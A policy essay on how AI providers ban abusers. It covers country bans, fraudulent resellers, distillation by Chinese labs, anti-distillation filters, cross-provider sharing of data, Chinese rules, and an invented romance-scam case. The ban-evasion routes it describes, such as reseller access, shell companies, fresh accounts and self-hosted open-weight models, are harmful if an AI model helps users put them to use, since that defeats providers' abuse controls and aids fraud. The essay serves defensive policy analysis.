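Anthropic gives national security as its reason for not selling Claude in China. A country ban also makes enforcement simpler, since the provider can close an account because of the user's location without proving what the user did.

However, most people in an excluded country are not abusers. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it considers adversaries and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses. The share of harmless work is presumably higher among students and shopkeepers.

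Some of these people turn to resellers, who can steal from them. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to "Claude" that actually connected customers to a different model, and its software stole their login details. Other resellers secretly keep conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such records for distillation. The country ban also makes abusers harder to find, because their requests arrive mixed with those of thousands of people who only wanted help with programming.

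Bans based on ownership affect fewer individuals than country bans and are better suited to blocking a rival company, though MiniMax's shell company shows how easily an owner can hide. Neither kind of ban is much use against a romance scam, because the scammers could be in a country where the provider sells its services.

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the US government had added no company to the Entity List for distillation by mid-October. Bills in Congress would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models but would not affect anyone who abuses an American one.

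#### Duties for resellers and clouds

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. Cloud companies objected to the expense and feared losing customers to foreign competitors, and the proposal had still not become a rule nearly two years later. A different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign data centres. It concerns the training of large models, so it will have little effect on a scammer who rents one machine.

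A less burdensome rule would require authorised resellers to attach a coded customer identifier to every request. OpenAI and Anthropic already let business customers do this. The provider could then ban one abusive customer without learning the person's name or cutting off the whole reseller. Unauthorised resellers would ignore the rule, but the missing identifiers would make them easier to recognise.

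#### Comparing traffic across providers

One payment card used for accounts at three companies is a strong sign of a reseller, but none of them can see the pattern alone. Some American developers already exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. The White House planned in April to share what the government knows with American AI companies, according to ASIS International. Lawfare published doubts that the plan would frighten China's AI companies.

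SecureWorld notes that the September advisory doesn't specify who should organise the comparison between competitors or what legal protection they would have. A permanent pool of everyone's cards and login records would also be the kind of large list that European privacy law restricts most. Providers could instead compare only accounts that one of them has already closed for a stated reason, as the investigator did with her card hashes. That would miss campaigns nobody has noticed yet, but it would expose the data of far fewer innocent customers.

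#### Defences that lawful users feel

Anthropic's defences against distillation also affect developers who do nothing wrong. According to its *Preserved thinking*, new API accounts on several models can no longer edit the context around Claude's reasoning during a conversation. On two newer models, the limit applies to every API account. Anthropic acknowledges that such editing has legitimate uses.

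Anthropic's filter for attempts to extract reasoning wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of requests, according to 许. At that rate, a provider with 100 million lawful requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. It also gave up what it called meaningful revenue from distillers, who had paid for trillions of tokens. A smaller provider might hesitate to give up such revenue.

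The agencies advise providers to alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them, since a warning would prompt them to switch to another route. A lawful company with heavy usage could therefore get worse answers and never learn why. The agencies say safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told, but the provider has to recognise them first. When the provider is sure a customer is distilling, an outright block is fairer because the customer can appeal.

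### The limit that open-weight models set

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. Banning a hacker who needs the best model therefore gives defenders a few months to fix the flaws that model can find, before the hacker can download an open one that is about as good. The estimate is an average across tests, and an open model may do better or worse on a particular task.

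Running a large model also costs money. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size on which Z.AI based its latest release, needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia B300 chip holds 288 gigabytes and cost about $7.19 an hour to rent in late November, according to The Business Times. Four of them would cost about $21,000 a month. A criminal gang that earns millions can pay that, but a lone hacker may not be able to. Many users of open-weight models instead buy access from a company that runs them, and that company can ban users as any other provider can.

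A romance scam needs a far less capable model. Models from two years ago could already write a convincing love letter in German, and a model that can do this runs on a single rented chip. A ban therefore doesn't stop a group from getting a model good enough for the scam, but the group loses time, a familiar tool and perhaps some staff who can't set up a new one.

The gap could widen. Reuters reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to foreign computing power. Better defences against distillation would have a similar effect, since several of the companies that distil Claude also publish open weights. But models that people have already downloaded will stay in use.

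### What Chinese providers do

Under China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider that finds customers using its service for illegal activity must warn them or limit or end their access. It must then keep the records and report to the authorities. Rules on synthetic media from the same year require users to register with their real identity, usually through a phone number. This may make it harder for a banned user in China to return than for one in the United States.

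The same rules count some political speech as illegal, so a provider that obeys them will also report critics of the government. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and don't cover a scammer abroad who has downloaded Qwen's weights.

Chinese and Western providers have few channels for cooperation. No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. But Zhipu signed the AI safety commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The signatories promised to work towards sharing information. Two years later, the US government accused Zhipu of distilling other signatories' models.

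The two countries' leaders have agreed that their governments will hold talks on AI, according to China's commerce ministry. Romance fraud would be a sensible place to start, because both governments want to stop it and sharing a warning about a stolen card reveals little about anyone's model, though distillation will probably take up most of the time.

### The invented case: a server in another country

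Two days after the raids, the scam group opens 12 new accounts at the American provider with new cards. The provider's software detects the parcel story in eight of them that afternoon, and a reviewer finds the other four by evening. The investigator sends the new card hashes to the French team under the existing agreement. This warning takes three hours to go out, compared with 12 days for her first. The French team closes six accounts.

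The managers then buy access from a reseller on Telegram. It works for nine days, until the reseller disappears with their prepaid balance. One of the workers knows how to set up an open-weight model, so they rent a server with a single graphics card in a third country for less than they had been paying the two providers.

Neither company can see the banned users any more. The detective in Hanover learns that they are back from a woman in Kassel whose name he had found on the seized server. She forwards him a message from a widowed engineer, who now asks for money for a hospital bill instead of a parcel. The link in it leads to the rented server. The hosting company tells the detective within a day that it doesn't look at what its customers run, and that it will hand over their details if a court in its own country orders it to. The woman asks him whether she should answer the engineer, and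 he tells her not to.
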